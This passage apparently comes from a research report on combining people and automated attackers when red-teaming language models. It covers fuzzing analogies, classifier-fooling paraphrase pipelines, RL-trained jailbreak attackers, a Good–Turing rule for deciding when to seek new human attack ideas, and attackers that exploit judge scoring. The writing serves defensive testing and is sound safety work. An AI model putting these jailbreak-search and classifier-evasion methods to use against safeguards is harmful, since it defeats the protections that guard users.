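A person can also improve the feedback a search receives. IJON, which Cornelius Aschermann and colleagues published in 2020, lets an analyst annotate a program's code to define what the fuzzer treats as progress. One line is usually enough, according to the tool's page, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*.

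In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with a maze game. Moving in each of the four directions runs a different piece of code, so a fuzzer covers nearly all the code within a few moves. After that, coverage is the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the exit. An analyst can add a line that reports the player's position, and the fuzzer then keeps any input that reaches a new square. With added lines like this, IJON found ten vulnerabilities that AFL and three more advanced tools had missed in programs from the earlier DARPA contest.

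Vadayath and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace the analyst. They had GPT‑4.1 write notes for the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the fuzzer had to finish levels. The fuzzer finished the same 18 of 28 levels in about the same time with the model's notes as with the original human ones.

On Magma's real software libraries, neither kind of note helped overall. AFL++ triggered 38 bugs without notes, 37 with human-written notes and 34 with model-written ones. This is disappointing because the researchers had placed the notes at known bugs, whose locations a real tester wouldn't know.

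The notes often led the fuzzer to spend effort in the wrong place. In one case, the fuzzer first triggered a bug after reaching its location about 4 million times, then reached that location 60 million more times. It missed another bug whose location it reached about 400,000 times, compared with 7 million without notes. Adding notes for one bug at a time didn't reliably solve the problem.

Other researchers have automated the analyst's part. Paliath, Trickel and colleagues built *SandPuppy*, which looks for variables worth tracking. *Following Dragons* (2026) describes a system guided by code review comments, so it still uses human knowledge but doesn't require anyone to write new notes.

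In a jailbreak search, the equivalent of a note is a rubric that gives partial credit. OpenAI rewards GPT‑Red's jailbreaks by how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The Magma results suggest using such guidance when a search is stuck on one goal and removing it once the search succeeds.

### Pipelines that combine people and language models

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project that combined human and automated attacks in stages. The researchers trained a classifier to detect when a character was injured in a sentence added to a story. Paid contractors then tried to write injuries it would miss. Next, GPT‑3 paraphrased their examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases the classifier labeled safe. Finally, contractors rewrote text with a tool that highlighted the most influential words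 and suggested replacements likely to fool the classifier.

Human labelers checked the results, and many of the attacks turned out not to contain an injury:

| Source | Examples used in training | Share labeled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT‑3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| People with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The paraphrases provided about 2,600 confirmed injuries, almost four times as many as the contractors had written themselves. But about four in five paraphrases were not confirmed as injuries, perhaps because the rewording had softened or removed the injury. The paraphrases were easy to produce, but people had to read all of them.

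The tool reduced the average time to find an attack from 20 minutes to 13. After the researchers trained the classifier on all these attacks, the average was 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The classifier is far simpler than a current chat model, so the exact times don't apply to one. Still, the tool saved at least a third of the contractors' time on both versions of the classifier.

Microsoft's red team uses a similar combination. Its PyRIT software rewrites prompts, runs automated attacks such as TAP and PAIR, and scores replies. People set priorities, define new kinds of harm and design attacks that combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that, even with this software, the team spent six weeks writing hundreds of test prompts and testing candidate versions of Microsoft's Phi‑3 models.

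One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that people must write the first examples in any field where a program has no data or experience to build on. The 2026 system from Padmakumar and colleagues is evidence against a strict version of this claim, because a model wrote all of the system's seed ideas. The researchers used these ideas to train a small attacker, Qwen3‑8B, by reinforcement learning. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on six new goals, such as getting a model to write malware.

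The two sets of figures came from different judges, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The targets were small models, and the published examples used familiar disguises, such as presenting a request as hypothetical. The study shows that a team can start without human-written attacks, but there's little sign that the attacker found new classes of attack.

OpenAI reports that people set GPT‑Red's goals and limits and can easily steer it with a few examples or general advice about strategy. A person with a new idea for an attack can therefore describe it and let GPT‑Red develop it, rather than write a polished attack themselves.

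Programs have the clearest advantage in varying and adapting attacks, because they can keep trying for longer than people can. A specialist who spends an afternoon rewording one prompt would probably do better to look for a different idea.

### When to ask people for new seeds

A team needs some way to tell when its search has become a poor source of new ideas. One method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next query will reveal a new attack class:

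chance of a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once / total queries.

Suppose a search has made 40,000 queries, including failures, and 12 attack classes have each appeared exactly once. If a randomly chosen query had come last, it would have revealed a new class only if no other query had produced that class. This is true of 12 of the 40,000 queries, so the estimated chance that the next query reveals a new class is 0.03%, and finding one should take about 3,300 queries.

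The team can compare this with the price of a specialist. If *n* is the number of queries, *f* the number of classes seen once, *c* the cost per query and *H* the cost of having a person find a class that the program hasn't found, the team should ask people for seeds when

*c* × *n* / *f* > *H*.

If a query costs 10 cents, including the judge, finding a new class by search costs about $330. A specialist who charges $120 an hour and needs four hours per new class costs $480, so the search is cheaper. If only six classes had appeared once, the search would cost about $670 per new class, and the specialist would be cheaper.

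These prices are only illustrative. A team can estimate *H* from a short trial, counting only classes missing from the program's results. It should bring people in somewhat earlier if their seeds usually lead the search to further classes, since the formula counts only the first. The estimate of the expected number of queries is imprecise when few classes have appeared only once. A count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16, which would change the estimate to 5,000 or 2,500.

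A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes independent queries, while most attack programs build on their successes. A program that finds a new class may immediately produce 50 variations of it. Few classes then stay at a count of one, so the estimate can fall almost to zero while the program is still finding new classes. A program rewarded for avoiding repetition can instead make the estimate too high.

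One solution is to count separate runs instead of queries. Suppose a team does 40 runs of 1,000 queries each, all with the same starting point and no shared discoveries. If six classes each appear in only one run, the next run should produce about 6/40, or 0.15, new classes, which is about one per 6,700 queries. If the attacker's parameters change during training, old runs are weak evidence about the next one, so the team should use only runs of the latest version.

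The search will also seem finished before it is if a program has sorted new kinds of attack into existing classes. People should therefore check the sorting, especially for attacks that fit their assigned class poorly.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the attacks that the search behind it could reach. A low estimate therefore can't show that the model is safe, and it is a reason to ask people for help. Whatever the estimate, teams should also ask people for new attacks whenever a product gains a new ability or a new source of outside text.

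### Why people should check the judge

When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can pass more failures than successes. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 queries really succeed, and the judge correctly passes 90% of these but wrongly passes 1% of the failures. It will pass 180 successes and 398 failures, so only 31% of the queries it passes will be real successes.

False successes can also distort the decision about when to ask people for seeds. A strange reply that the judge mislabels as a success may look like a class seen only once. If six of the 12 classes seen only once are errors, finding a new class takes about 6,700 queries instead of 3,300. Someone should read all 12 before the team relies on the estimate.

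A search makes judge errors worse because it repeats whatever earns a reward. In an early experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time and used a single detector to reward them. These attackers usually produced simpler attacks and exploited the scoring more often than the later system, which used varied goals and rubrics.

The malware detector looked only for code in the reply. One attack that the researchers present as successful asked for a simple network-monitoring script, and the target provided a basic one with a warning to get permission before using it. A person would probably have hesitated to call this script malware. The researchers acknowledge that some of the behavior they counted was broader than the dangerous kind.

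OpenAI uses two filters to stop GPT‑Red from earning easy rewards for jailbreaks. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate or otherwise rework it. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. These filters catch only tricks that someone has anticipated or noticed, so people need to keep reading examples to find others.

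People can estimate how many reported successes are real by checking only a random sample. If they check 100 and find that 31 are real, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%. The team should also use a judge that wasn't used to train the attacker, since the attacker may have learned to exploit the original one.

Finding the successes that a judge missed is harder. In the example, the judge missed 20 among about 39,400 rejected attempts, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. People will find more by reading attempts that the judge narrowly rejected or that two judges scored differently. But this will miss successes that neither judge was built to recognize, so a small random sample is also worth reading.

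The team needs specialists to review samples about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical or biological weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable on these subjects. An ordinary tester may not know whether instructions for a dangerous procedure would work either.

### Turning a find into a repair

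Once a team has confirmed an attack, a program can produce many variations to train the model on. People need to decide whether training is the right fix. Microsoft's video-processing product needed a newer version of FFmpeg and tighter limits on what that component could access, and training the model would have provided neither.

A model can also learn to resist particular examples without resisting the whole class. OpenAI tested for this by training GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT‑Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also held some kinds of task out of training, including all coding tasks for agents. GPT‑5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The resistance extended beyond the training examples, though many attacks still worked.

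Another test is to have people attack the repaired model and measure how long they take. Ziegler and colleagues found that training roughly doubled the time contractors needed, with or without the tool. Unlike the success rate on old attacks, this measure shows how much more work an attacker would have to do. Microsoft's team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new problems.

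### What to show people before they write

People who see the program's attacks can avoid repeating them and may notice an idea worth developing. But they may also start to think of similar attacks, which would undercut the main reason for involving people. None of the studies here directly tested which effect is stronger for jailbreaks.

HaCRS provides some evidence for showing people more information. When it added suggested inputs and other hints to the screen, workers contributed about twice as many useful inputs before running out of ideas on programs with understandable actions, and the improvement was even larger on the other programs. But workers could see earlier sessions both with and without the hints, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have tried on their own. HaCRS also discouraged copying by rewarding workers only for reaching new code, which a jailbreak competition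 that rewards any success doesn't do.

A sensible compromise is to have people write their first attacks without seeing the program's, then show them a short list of the classes of attack it has found and ask for different ones. Because people can't copy the program in the first round, those attacks give a fairer measure of how much the two sets overlap. A larger team could randomly choose who sees the list at the start and compare how many new classes each group finds.

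Showing people less material can also protect them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may have to read a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They recommend letting red teamers step away when they need to and providing mental health support, but they don't measure the harm or test which kinds of support work.

Automation doesn't necessarily reduce this burden. If a program sends people only the worst replies, they may spend less time reading but see more disturbing material per hour. Teams can limit each person's share of this work and use harmless substitutes for some goals. For example, a tester could develop a new idea by getting a model to reveal a secret word, as in many of the Crucible challenges, then have a program try the same idea on harmful requests. Someone would still have to check a sample of the replies, and the test's budget should include the cost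 of supporting that person.
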